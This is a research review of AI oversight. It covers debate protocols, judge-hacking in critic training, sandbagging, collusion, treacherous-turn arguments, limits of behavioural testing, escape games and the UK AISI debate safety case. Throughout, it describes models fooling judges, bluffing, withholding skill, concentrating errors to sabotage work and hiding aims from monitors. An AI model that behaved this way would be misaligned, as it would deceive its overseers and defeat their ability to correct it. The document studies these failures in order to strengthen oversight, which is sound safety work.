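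Let $L$ be the number of rounds of division. If the argument is stable and Alice knows the answers to all the smaller claims, an honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{L+1}}$$

against any Bob. For every Alice, honest or not, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff down to

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{Alice's answer is right})}{\rho^{L+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that Bob can shrink by doing more computation. An Alice who is right on 60% of questions therefore earns at most about 60% of what the honest Alice is sure of, so training for the payoff should push her towards right answers.

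The second bound doesn't require stability. If Alice uses an unstable argument, she loses even when she is right. The protocol then rejects some true answers, but the instability doesn't cause it to accept false ones.

This is the closest theory comes to supporting the reply that added capability helps both sides. In the proof, Bob uses Alice's own strategy as a component, so he improves when she does, and his effort is a multiple of hers. That multiple can be very large because it contains the factor $2^{3w}$, where $w$ is the number of smaller claims per round. Each additional claim multiplies his effort by about eight, and ten claims give a factor of about a billion. This is an upper bound from a proof, and a trained model might need much less effort.

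Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who corrected an error in the theorem in July 2026, acknowledge its limits. It concerns averages over many questions and doesn't guarantee that the judge is right about any particular one. It assumes that the human check at the end is sound. It also proves only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof's procedure for constructing him cannot be run, because every step requires the true answers, which only exponential computation could supply. Whether ordinary training would produce a similar Bob is an empirical question.

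### DeepMind's experiment

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested a much simpler game in which nobody divides the problem into parts. A solver answers a competition mathematics problem, a critic writes an objection, and a judge decides whether the final answer is right. One model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both solver and critic under different instructions. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never updated. On its own, the judge solved 66 to 67% of the problems. The solver began slightly below that and soon passed it.

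The judge gave eight separate votes on each exchange. If six were in the solver's favour, the solver's reward was $r = 0.75$ and the critic's was $1 - r = 0.25$. The solver and critic could both reason at length in private, but the judge saw only what they chose to present, and the critic was penalised for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that based the reward on them. In the baseline, the solver trained against the same judge without a critic.

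To measure the judge's reliability they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is equal to

$$(d - f)\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{s(1-s)}},$$

where $d$ is the error detection rate, $f$ the share of right solutions that the judge rejects, $a$ the solver's accuracy and $s$ the share of all solutions that the judge accepts. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Take 70 right solutions and 30 wrong ones. A judge who accepts 63 of the right ones and rejects 18 of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 81% and an MCC of 0.53. If she begins to wave things through, accepting 69 right ones and rejecting only 3 wrong ones, her accuracy slips to 72% but her MCC drops to 0.20. The measure also falls if she starts rejecting right solutions, which will matter below.

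| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy and the judge's MCC fall |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stays near its peak, and the MCC holds up much longer |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the true answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues regard the two-point gain as less important than what happened after the peak. A developer without the true answers can't see the peak and so doesn't know when to stop training, but with the critic, training past it did little harm.

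The two-point difference is based on three runs without the critic and four with it, which differed in word limit or instructions. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they counted repeated answers to the same problem as independent. The difference between the curves after the peak does not depend on that calculation.

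#### What the models learned to write

Without a critic, the solver learned to win by inserting comments in which it posed as the judge, or as a critic who had approved the solution. About 90% of its outputs contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The solver also wrote in an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

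Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did not see the same hacking when the solver faced a critic, although the solver still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Some of the critic's objections identified steps that the solver had really skipped, but others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. One version of the instructions told the critic to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. The critic often did this early in training but rarely by the end, because confirming a solution reduced its reward.

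In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues defend some of the critic's behaviour. They say the critic can behave like a lawyer who argues a case whatever its merits, because the developer keeps only the solver's first answer. In their view, the critic is useful because the solver has to write solutions that survive its attack. But they also describe capital letters, bold type and demands that the judge recognise a catastrophic flaw, which they regard as attempts to hack the judge.

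#### Limits on the critic

In preliminary runs without word limits, the critic's objections grew long, it won almost every exchange by exploiting the judge's preference for long text, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The word limits kept this in check. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think hacking the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless the developer restrains the players. The critic moves last and can adapt to what the solver has written, while the solver has to anticipate every possible attack.

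This qualifies the reply considerably. Adding a second learner creates a second search for the judge's errors while the first continues, and in this case keeping the two in balance took a rule chosen after some failed attempts. A 150-word limit could also prevent the critic from explaining subtle errors, which are the ones a weak judge needs help with.

Some evidence suggests that the judge also held the critic back. When the researchers had solvers and critics from different stages of training play each other, they found that the critic stopped improving consistently after roughly the first 25% of training, and the solver after about 40%. In a separate experiment, the critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong fairly well when its reward was based on the true answers, but learned only slowly when its reward depended on bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Elasky and colleagues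 had found that an honest critic helps when it can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better than the judge can. Here the critic could learn to tell them apart, but had difficulty convincing the judge.

#### A weaker judge, and players told to mislead

In a second set of runs, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, the solver hacked this judge sooner. Adding a critic helped, and giving the solver a turn to answer the critic helped more. With that extra turn, the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and a critic alone. The extra turn had made no improvement with the stronger judge.

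This result is the closest to a test of the reply because it shows that more debate can make up for a less capable judge. The transcripts make it less reassuring. When each side had only one turn, the critic relied on bluffs, including invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. The solver's rebuttal was full of capital letters and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after seeing it, and final accuracy was better.

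The researchers also instructed the solver to give wrong answers. At first it obeyed, sometimes clumsily, and in one solution it wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. With training, its accuracy rose to a peak similar to the one under normal instructions, with or without a critic. The researchers suggest that ignoring the instruction was the easiest way to win. When they also told the critic to mislead the handicapped judge, the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors and the judge kept believing them, but the solver's accuracy still improved.

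They call this a relatively mild stress test, and it is milder than it may look because the instruction to be wrong conflicted with the reward from the first step, which gave training a visible behaviour to penalise. A model with a lasting aim of its own could answer correctly throughout training and still keep that aim.

### Contrary and weaker results

Other researchers trained or simulated critics in the same period, with less favourable results. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues discuss an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as both solver and critic on mathematics problems that were easier relative to the model's ability. The solver became more accurate, but the judge became less reliable because the critic learned to win with spurious objections. In a version with two critiques, the critic learned to agree with the solution first and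 denounce it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer respond. The judge then rejected correct solutions increasingly often.

A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, possibly because the training method described in the previous section compares each solution only with other solutions to the same problem. Suppose right solutions used to score 0.9 and wrong ones 0.6, and a critic lowers every score by 0.6. The judge is now inclined to reject everything, so the verdicts are useless. But right solutions still score 0.3 more than wrong ones, so training still favours them. If the critic wins every exchange, however, right and wrong solutions both score zero and the solver has nothing to learn from. That may be what happened when DeepMind removed the word limit, although Kenton, Janzer and colleagues do not say so.

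Whether a lying critic is acceptable depends on what the oversight is for. A developer who wants a better solver can perhaps tolerate one, up to a point, but someone who needs to know whether a particular code change is safe cannot, because the verdict has to be right.

#### Whether the critic has to learn

Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment questioned whether training the critic contributes anything. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), they imitated training by selecting from many attempts. For each of 28 programming tasks, puzzles and formal proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every pair. They used the scores to calculate how accurate the chosen solution would be if each side kept the best of several attempts.

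Selecting programming solutions by the judge's score alone made them less accurate, even though the judge rated them higher. With a critic present, accuracy rose, but using the best of ten critiques rather than a random one made almost no difference. A round of rebuttals helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs, where giving the solver more time to think worked better than debate.

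Arcadia Alignment does not treat this as proof that critics don't need to learn. In several settings the solver was already close to the highest accuracy it could reach, and the method was too noisy to detect small gains. The solver and critic also worked without private reasoning, so the critic often raised objections and then withdrew them, which probably made the judge less likely to accept valid ones.

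DeepMind's preliminary experiments suggest the opposite. Critics frozen during the solver's training did no better than having no critic, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues concluded that the two have to learn together. The results are compatible if one considers how far the solver moved. A frozen critic is, in effect, part of the judge. The pair is harder to fool than the judge alone, but because it doesn't change, the solver may find its weaknesses over long training. On the scale that Gao and colleagues used, picking the best of twenty solutions moves the solver a distance of only about 1.4, hardly more than in Khan's experiments.

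Selection also works on one question at a time, so it can't reveal a trick that works on all of them. DeepMind's study suggests that such tricks matter. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the problems, skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems much better than skill at mathematics. Posing as the judge works on any problem, unlike a method for solving one kind of equation.

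#### Training the estimator

Only one of these experiments used the protocol with the theorem, and that experiment failed to get started. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters as prover and estimator, on questions about the long stories in QuALITY. Larger models checked the final claims. The estimator learned from the Brier score, which is the squared difference between its probability and the truth, so always answering 50% scores 0.25.

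Neither side learned much. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy wavered around 60%, and in a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter models the estimates stayed close to 50%. The smaller claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. The prover hardly changed during training, and its average reward was at or below zero for most of that time.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and not only to scale. Their evidence doesn't establish that. The prover barely changed, so the experiment cannot show what behavior the incentives would produce if it responded to them. Guan and Hou list small models, shallow debates and noisy checks among the limitations. They also say that they did not test obfuscated arguments and that the result does not refute the theory. The result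 does show that the protocol is hard to learn. Arnesen and colleagues had trained a model of similar size to win ordinary debates about the same stories, but they first had it imitate existing debates, and it never had to divide a claim into parts.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Room for improvement | Restraint on the critic | Overseen model's accuracy | Judge's reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
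| Kenton, Janzer and colleagues | Large: solver starts below 67% | Word limit | Rises and stays up | Holds |
| Wells and colleagues | Small: model had nearly mastered the problems | No limit that stopped spurious objections | Rises | Falls |
| Arcadia Alignment | Small in several settings | Selection only, no training | Rises in most settings | Not the main measure |
| Guan and Hou | Large, but models too weak to use it | Critic replaced by an estimator | No clear learning | Estimator stays poorly calibrated |

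Kenton, Janzer and colleagues attribute the contrast with Wells to saturation, meaning that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems and its judge could already recognise most of the right answers. They think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). DeepMind used harder problems and stronger models, and updated all of the models' parameters.

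Saturation could also affect what the critic learns. A critic that is rewarded only when the judge rejects a solution can get that reward honestly only when the solution is wrong. If 30% of solutions are wrong, it can practise finding real errors in 30% of exchanges. If only 3% are wrong, it must invent an error to be rewarded in the other 97%, and training will mostly make it better at inventing errors. None of these experiments isolated this effect, and the differences in word limits, models and problems would be enough to explain the results without it.

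If the effect is real, it weakens the reply. As overseen models become more capable, they make fewer errors on any given set of tasks, so the critic's training shifts from detecting errors towards bluffing just when the remaining errors are hardest to find. A developer could counter this by moving to harder tasks, as DeepMind did, or by penalising the critic for attacking correct solutions, which requires a way of knowing which solutions are correct.

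### How far the reply reaches

The DeepMind result counts against the strong version of the argument under training pressure. The solver overtook an unchanged judge, but oversight did not deteriorate as it did without a critic. The experiments with fixed judges had made that deterioration seem almost inevitable. Kenton and colleagues themselves suspect that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws unless something else in the process prevents it.

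The main experiment has only one overseen model, so it does not yet show a favourable scaling trend. That would require several overseen models of increasing capability, each trained with its own critic against the same judge. The solver's accuracy rose by roughly ten points within the run. Adding the handicapped judge varies only the judge's capability. The judge and solver also came from the same family and probably make similar mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues warn that people supervising a much more capable system might fail in different ways.

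Using mathematics made the judge's task easier in one way and harder in another. This judge could solve two thirds of the problems unaided, far more than we could expect of a person assessing a long research plan. Where there is no agreed answer, a plausible argument may be much harder to distinguish from a sound one. But the judge had to rule on the final answer alone. Even when the critic exposed a flaw in the working, the judge still had to decide whether the answer happened to be right, which can be harder than recognising the flaw. Debate might do better on tasks where the judge assesses the quality of the reasoning.

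For a strategic model, the reply depends on a condition that no experiment here tested. Debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win, and Kenton and colleagues note that models which are already misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. They plan to start debate training before the models are inclined to collude. They hope that accurate rewards will then prevent a kind of misalignment that training can cause, in which a model that is often rewarded for getting round its instructions becomes generally willing to do so.

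## When the model plans around its overseers

Training pressure selects only for the judge's approval. A model with its own aim treats approval as a means to that aim, and can behave well or badly depending on what it predicts the reviewer will do. Experiments with fixed judges and trained critics measure how well oversight holds up if training pushes a model towards approval, but not if the model chooses when to seek approval.

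### What a favourable curve takes for granted

Anyone who measures a judge's reliability treats the outputs they check as a fair sample of all outputs. Suppose a reviewer who can recognise any security hole she sees examines 300 randomly chosen code changes and finds none. She can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the changes contain one. This holds only if the model writes the same code whether or not she checks it. If the model behaves well whenever it expects a check, the 300 clean changes are evidence only of how it behaves at those times, and checking 3,000 wouldn't help.

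A model that fails selectively, like the earlier one that submits only errors its judge tends to miss, undermines a different assumption, that the average error detection rate describes the errors that matter. A better judge may not help. If one judge catches three equally common kinds of error 90%, 60% and 5% of the time, and a better one catches them 95%, 80% and 5% of the time, the average rises from 52% to 60%, but a model that submits only the third kind gets 95% of its errors past either judge. A more capable model will probably predict the judge better, so as capability grows, the detection rate for the errors it submits moves from the judge's average towards the judge's minimum, and the average can rise without any gain in safety.

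The curve plots the judge's reliability against the overseen model's measured capability, which also depends on how the model behaves. A model that sandbags, or deliberately does badly on tests, appears weaker than it is. The developer then concludes that the judge can handle a model of modest capability, and chooses checks suited to one. If stronger models sandbag more than weaker ones, skill at evasion will also seem to grow more slowly with capability than it really does, and that alone will make the trend look favourable.

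Debate assumes that the model on the honest side tries to win. In the logistic model used earlier for assigned debates, two equally skilled debaters and a truth advantage of 1.1 give a judge who is right 75% of the time. If the honest side argues 2.2 units below its ability (with $k = 1$), the judge is right only 25% of the time. Two copies of one model may be able to coordinate this without exchanging messages, by predicting what each other will do. Training penalises a critic for losing, but a critic that stays silent about one flaw in ten thousand exchanges gives up almost no reward, and the judge can't distinguish its silence from the absence of a flaw.

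### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) tells a story in which a good safety record misleads people. Early driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians. Investigators blame the software's poor judgement, engineers build smarter systems, and accidents become rarer. People conclude from real data that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a much more general system in a closed environment, finds that it behaves better as its intelligence grows, and releases it. Once the system is too strong to stop, it acts on aims it had hidden. Bostrom summarises the pattern as "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous", and calls the system's change in behaviour a treacherous turn.

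The data in the story are accurate, and the favourable trend is real until it reverses. A cooperative system would have produced the same record up to that point.

Bostrom warns against imagining the treacherous turn too narrowly. A model might accept being shut down, or even malfunction in a way that reassures the engineers, if it expected them to build a successor with similar goals and trust it more. Overseers looking for signs of self-preservation would miss this model. In another example, an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful, earning money and answering questions well. Later it becomes capable enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. It had no secret plan before then, so even a perfect lie detector would have found nothing.

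In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the legal scholar John Danaher examines how this idea affects ordinary reasoning from experience by comparing it with a defence of belief in God. Sceptical theists hold that suffering which looks pointless may serve a purpose beyond human understanding, so nobody can infer from appearances that it is pointless. Similarly, if Bostrom's argument is right, nobody can infer that an AI is safe from the fact that it looks safe. Danaher thinks that losing this inference has serious consequences. Bostrom also suggests that an AI might fail hard tests on purpose to hide its abilities, and if that is possible, a system already in use might be doing it now.

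Danaher sees two ways to respond. One is to treat this consequence as absurd and revise the idea, much as people sensibly carry on as if the sun will rise tomorrow, even though David Hume argued that past sunrises cannot prove it. The other is to accept the consequence, in which case people should worry even more than Bostrom does and perhaps stop AI research altogether. Both responses treat testing as all-or-nothing, but probabilities allow something in between.

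### What a clean record can separate

Let $A$ be the hypothesis that a model is aligned, meaning that it has no aim that conflicts with its overseers', and $S$ the hypothesis that it is strategic and behaves well for now. If $D$ is the record of its behaviour, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(S \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid S)}.$$

The last fraction compares how probable the record is under each hypothesis. If the record is equally probable under both, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however long the record is.

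A clean test record can still rule out other hypotheses. Suppose a developer starts out 70% confident that a model is aligned, gives a 20% chance that it is openly faulty and would fail one test in ten, and gives a 10% chance that it is strategic and would pass every test. After fifty clean tests, the probability that the model is openly faulty is close to zero, confidence in alignment has risen to 87%, and the probability that the model is strategic has risen to 12.5%. Further tests can add almost nothing, because the odds between aligned and strategic remain at 7 to 1.

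If an honest model and a strategic one would both make a judge look more reliable with each generation, the apparent improvement doesn't help us determine which kind of model we have.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states this limit as a theorem. If two hypotheses about a model assign the same probability to everything a tester could observe, no analysis of the test results can distinguish them. Passing the tests therefore establishes only that the model belongs to a class of models that comply under the test conditions. The theorem assumes that testing is finite and that the model can respond to some cue associated with being tested. It does not assume that the model is deceptive. The same problem arises if a model behaves differently on inputs that look like test questions simply because its training never covered anything else.

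Santos-Grueiro also stresses that tests remain useful for finding violations. And although any link between a cue and testing makes the problem possible, a weak link won't make the two hypotheses predict exactly the same results. Suppose a strategic model fails to recognise a share $u$ of checks, misbehaves with probability $m$ when it thinks nobody is checking, and the judge catches that misbehaviour with probability $d$. It passes $n$ checks with probability

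$$(1 - umd)^n.$$

A strategic model can avoid detection by misbehaving rarely, even if it doesn't recognise every test. Suppose a misaligned model fails to recognise 5% of checks, misbehaves in a fifth of those, and the judge catches half of the misbehaviour. Each check then has a 0.5% chance of exposing it, so a thousand clean checks would raise the odds that a model is aligned from 7 to 1 to about 1,050 to 1, which is strong evidence of alignment. But if the misaligned model misbehaves in only one in ten thousand of the checks it fails to recognise, the same thousand clean checks leave the odds at just over 7 to 1.

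The formula is more favourable to the overseer when the model is too weak to hide its aims, like the DeepMind solver that revealed its instruction to be wrong, because $u$ and $d$ are then both large. But such evidence is easiest to get from the least dangerous models, and a clean result may not carry over to a more capable successor.

The other favourable case is a check that the model cannot recognise, such as an audit of ordinary work selected after the model has finished it. A model that cannot tell which changes will be examined must behave well on all of them or risk exposure. If it does behave well, the developer benefits a good deal, even without learning anything about the model's aims. The audit stops deterring the model when it has an opportunity so large that exposure afterwards no longer matters, which is when Bostrom expects the treacherous turn.

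Evidence from inside the model could also help distinguish the hypotheses, since two models may act alike for different reasons. Bostrom, quoted by Danaher, objects that a sufficiently intelligent AI would suspect surveillance and adjust its thinking. Doing so while still planning effectively might be extremely hard. Bostrom's argument makes it conceivable, but doesn't establish how capable a model would need to be, or whether any model could do it.

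### Four games against an instructed opponent

In most experiments, the models cooperate or argue as told, and researchers measure how well judges do as those models become more capable. Engels and colleagues instead told models to defeat their overseers and measured how both sides' skill grew. They used fourteen models, from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, though two of the games each left out one model. They measured general ability by each model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models. In each game it played, a model also received the two ratings described earlier, one as Guard (overseer) and one as Houdini (opponent).

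| Game | The overseer's task | Change in skill as general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must work out which player is secretly killing them | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the right answer after three rounds of argument | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor must notice that a program contains a hidden fault | Opponents improve steeply, auditors hardly at all | 10.0% |
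| Wargames | A monitor must stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | Monitors improve, the fictional AI stays level | 9.4% |

The percentages in the last column are estimates for nested oversight. In this process, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one, until the process reaches the target. Oversight succeeds only if every step does. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps from the lines they had fitted to the ratings.

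Adding intermediate models between the trusted overseer and the target makes each opponent easier to beat, but each added step is another chance to fail. Suppose that, on both sides, skill at the game rises one point for every point of general ability. Suppose also that the target is 400 points more capable than the overseer in general, but the two are equally skilled at the game. Direct oversight then succeeds 50% of the time. With one intermediate model, the chance of success is 76% at each of two steps, or 58% overall. With two, it is 82% at each of three steps, but only 56% overall.

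In all four games, estimated success generally falls as the gap widens. Debate's estimated success rate of 51.7% is far higher than the rates in the other games, but hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. In the other games, an overseer playing at random would almost never win.

The 400-point gap is also wider than the 274 points between the strongest and weakest models Engels and colleagues tested, so the estimates extend the fitted lines beyond the data. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that errors could compound if the steps aren't. A strategic model makes this problem worse, because if it behaved well to pass its own inspection, the developer would make it the overseer of the next model.

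#### What the slopes say

In the strong version of the argument, capability improves evasion more than detection. In three of the four games, it improved detection more, so a developer who improved both sides equally would expect oversight to get better. The low percentages apply to a different case, where the overseer is much less capable than the model it oversees.

The exception, Backdoor Code, is less alarming than its slopes make it look. A Houdini won only if its altered program passed the original tests, gave a wrong output on an input the Houdini had chosen, and got past the auditor. Stronger models won more often because more of their hidden faults worked, but their working faults were no more likely to escape notice. The steep slope therefore comes from programming skill and is little evidence of better concealment. Even the strongest Houdinis won only about half their games against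 the weakest auditors. However, the faults were often obvious to people, and each was confined to a single program, whereas a real attack could spread across many files.

The evidence for the favourable slopes has weaknesses too. In debate, the curve rose because judges improved. Stronger debaters neither helped nor hurt them, whereas Khan and colleagues had found that stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts. Engels and colleagues used only twenty questions from each of four collections, and on one collection neither side's skill changed much. In Wargames, a third model narrated events and decided after five rounds whether the AI had escaped. This narrator often reused stock material, and the same invented scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, appeared in 12% of the transcripts. Most models used similar strategies, which Engels and colleagues think may explain why stronger ones escaped no more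 often.

#### Why an instruction is not an aim

These models planned against an overseer, so the games come closer to strategic opposition than the experiments with debaters assigned to opposite sides. The main difference from strategic opposition is that every Houdini had to attack in every game and couldn't wait for a less careful auditor. If a strategic model could wait for a good opportunity, the average success rate of forced attacks would understate the danger.

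The instruction also gives the overseer a warning that a reviewer of ordinary code changes doesn't have. The auditor knew to look for a hidden fault, and the monitor knew that the AI might try to escape. And the models may not have tried their hardest. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play Wargames so often that Engels and colleagues left it out. A model that played reluctantly without saying so would lower the measured skill of the Houdinis, and so could a strategic model with a reason to hide its ability.

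Engels and colleagues list their reliance on prompting as a limitation and say that training models to behave adversarially over time would be more realistic. They couldn't train several of the models this way because those models are proprietary. They add that a model that describes a clever escape in a make-believe game may be unable to carry one out.

Still, a model draws on the same knowledge of programming and persuasion whether it was instructed to attack or chose to. Developers can learn something from the games about how fast that knowledge grows, but much less about when a model would use it or whether it is inclined to.

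### Whether bad aims would show early

Critics of Bostrom's story can reply that aims probably don't appear fully formed in a model already skilled enough to hide them. If aims emerge gradually, the first models to have them should hide them badly, and developers would see clumsy attempts before competent ones. During that early period, $u$ and $d$ in the formula above would be high, and developers could learn a lot from a clean record.

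The reply is plausible, and it gives developers a reason to examine weaker models closely. But early signs are useful only if people interpret them correctly. In Bostrom's story, everyone mistakes the early failures for ordinary incompetence that more intelligence will fix, and for a time more intelligence does reduce them.

If developers respond to a sign by training the model until the visible misbehaviour disappears, they repeat the selection that made the fixed judges less reliable. They can then no longer tell whether the aim is gone or just harder to see. A sign remains better evidence if developers do not use it as a training signal.

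The period of clumsiness might also be short. Danaher calls it the only chink of light in Bostrom's account, but Bostrom imagines an AI that realises it needs to deceive and quickly hides that realisation. If capability jumps far enough from one model to the next, no released model may fall within that period. In the happy sponsor case, there are no early signs of deceit, because the AI has nothing to hide until it finds the better method.

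### Continued training where errors are cheap

A more developed reply tries to make the model's aims matter less. In 2025 Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. They propose to train a model by debate and keep training it throughout deployment. Debates would assess its answers and actions in use, and the results would feed into further training with the same reward.

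The system in the example does AI research. One copy advises developers but cannot run code. Another works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps twelve hours, and returns a research paper. A version of the model trained as a checker then debates the paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. Afterwards they reset the data centre.

The argument has four parts. Training must bring the debaters close to their best possible play, and at that point the system must be wrong in no more than a small share $\varepsilon$ of cases. Continued training must keep the error rate that low during use. Finally, a system with that error rate must be unable to cause an unacceptable outcome. For this last part, UK AISI assumes that every remaining error does as much damage as a highly competent schemer could make it do. The developers therefore don't have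 to establish whether the model is scheming, which, by the likelihood argument, a clean record cannot establish.

Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, or one error per run on average, and that sabotaging a paper takes ten bad actions. If errors fall at random, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. But a strategic model could concentrate its errors in a few runs. Over a thousand runs, the same error rate allows a thousand errors, enough to sabotage a hundred papers and leave the other nine hundred faultless. UK AISI relies on frequent retraining and on resetting the data centre to prevent this. It acknowledges that the argument fails if runs can coordinate, and that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating.

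Continued training addresses the worry that a model will behave well only under examination. If the developers score every output, the model has no unexamined outputs on which to behave differently. They would also notice if the error rate began to drift, provided the debates could detect the errors. The model could still fail selectively by concentrating its errors where the debates don't catch them, so the proposal limits how much harm those errors can do.

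That limit requires what Paul Christiano calls a low-stakes setting, where a few decisions can do only a little damage before the next round of training. Tidying a company's internal documentation would qualify, but the login service from earlier might not, since one security hole could expose every account before anyone could correct the model. UK AISI accepts that the argument fails in high-stakes use and suggests training on proposed actions before the system carries them out. It says nobody could yet make a strong safety case from the sketch, partly because good human judgement at the end of each debate may be among the hardest things to secure.

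One commenter on the UK AISI sketch doubted that two superhuman debaters would explain subtle truths rather than compete to manipulate the judge. Someone replying in the same discussion conceded the uncertainty, but expected debates that focus on single claims to favour honesty more than ordinary debates do, because a debater can lose on one inconsistency and cannot hide it among many other statements.

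#### Behaviour that training never sees

UK AISI itself identifies a larger gap in the proposal. Training can only reinforce behaviour that the model produces. If a critic knows a decisive objection but never raises it, the critic gets no reward for raising it and doesn't learn to do so. When a model avoids certain behaviour in order to steer its own training, researchers call it exploration hacking. This would allow withheld skill and coordination between debaters to persist, because the penalty for losing cannot correct a critic that never tries the argument that would win.

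Training also has an advantage here because the model has to hold back almost perfectly. If a critic accidentally raises a strong objection in 1% of exchanges, a million exchanges will contain 10,000 examples, and training will reinforce each one. That may be enough to recover many ordinary skills, but it won't recover knowledge that the model never produces by accident. Another commenter on the sketch gives the example of a secret password that the model knows and the developers could check. If the password had twelve random letters, a random guess would be right about once in 95 quadrillion attempts.

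UK AISI wants a guarantee that the model isn't passing up substantial reward. It hopes this will be easier to establish than the absence of scheming, because developers can define and measure reward. One idea is to let a trusted model make many attempts at a task, estimate how much reward further exploration would bring, and be suspicious of an untrusted model that earns less. But the trusted model is probably weaker, so the comparison sets only a minimum and can't reveal any skill the untrusted model has beyond it. The commenter who raised the password example thinks a complete solution would be nearly as hard as alignment, since it would mean making an AI reveal anything it knows that people could verify. UK AISI says it doesn't yet know how to obtain such guarantees.

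### Whether training produces such aims at all

A model may never acquire an aim that conflicts with its overseers' aims. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that models deliberately trained to avoid exploring can resist later training, but judged that the frontier models of the time had no tendency to do so on their own.

If this reply is right, the argument about the curves remains valid but applies to no real system. Favourable trends would still be weak evidence about a strategic model, just as a bridge's record in calm weather is weak evidence about how it would handle an earthquake, but a town without earthquakes could reasonably ignore the problem. Danaher's complaint about low standards of possibility has some force here, because the possibility that a model is hiding its aims is not by itself a reason to give the idea a probability of 10%, as in the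 example above, instead of one in a million.

However, the claim that a model is unlikely to have hidden aims needs evidence, and a clean record can supply only part of it. The rest has to come from knowing how training shapes a model's aims, from checks the model cannot recognise, or from evidence about its internal workings. This evidence also becomes outdated as developers change how they train each generation. Training on longer tasks with rewards for final results, for example, might favour planning that today's methods do not. Someone who trusts a new model because its predecessors had no hidden aims is also extrapolating, and needs a reason to think that whatever prevented those aims still applies.

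## Experiments that could test the argument

Almost every curve relating oversight to capability so far comes from an experiment with one kind of opposition and its own judge and tasks. If two curves differ, the cause may be opposition or anything else that changed between the experiments. A single experiment that varies both capability and opposition, and keeps everything else the same, could distinguish these explanations.

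### Crossing capability with opposition

Suppose one judge, with fixed weights and instructions, oversees four models of increasing skill. All four models write code changes for the same tasks, and hidden tests establish which changes work. Each model works first as an honest assistant, then under instructions to defend a faulty change, then after training on the judge's verdicts, and finally after training to slip faults past the judge while otherwise behaving well. The last condition stands in for strategic opposition. Researchers measure the error detection rate for each of the sixteen combinations of model and condition.

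| Condition | If the trend depends on the model's cooperation | If the trend is robust |
|---|---|---|
| Honest assistance | Detection rises with capability | Detection rises with capability |
| Assigned opposition | Rises more slowly, or stays flat | Still rises |
| Training pressure | Flat or falling | Still rises |
| Strategic opposition | Falling | Still rises |

The predictions are about how detection changes with capability, and opposition can lower detection without changing that slope. For example, the judge might catch 40, 50, 60 and 70% of the four honest models' errors, in order of increasing capability. If it caught 20, 30, 40 and 50% after the models were trained to work against it, oversight would be worse but would still improve with capability. If it caught 40, 35, 30 and 25%, oversight would decline with capability.

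If the judge learned during the experiment, the result would be harder to interpret. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), agents trained on search questions and online shopping while the researchers kept updating the monitor that looked for deception. A smaller monitor caught less deception during training and needed more updates, but deception was about equally low by the end with either monitor. This is encouraging for developers, who can also update their monitors, but it doesn't show how well a given judge performs against a stronger model, because the monitor had changed by the end.

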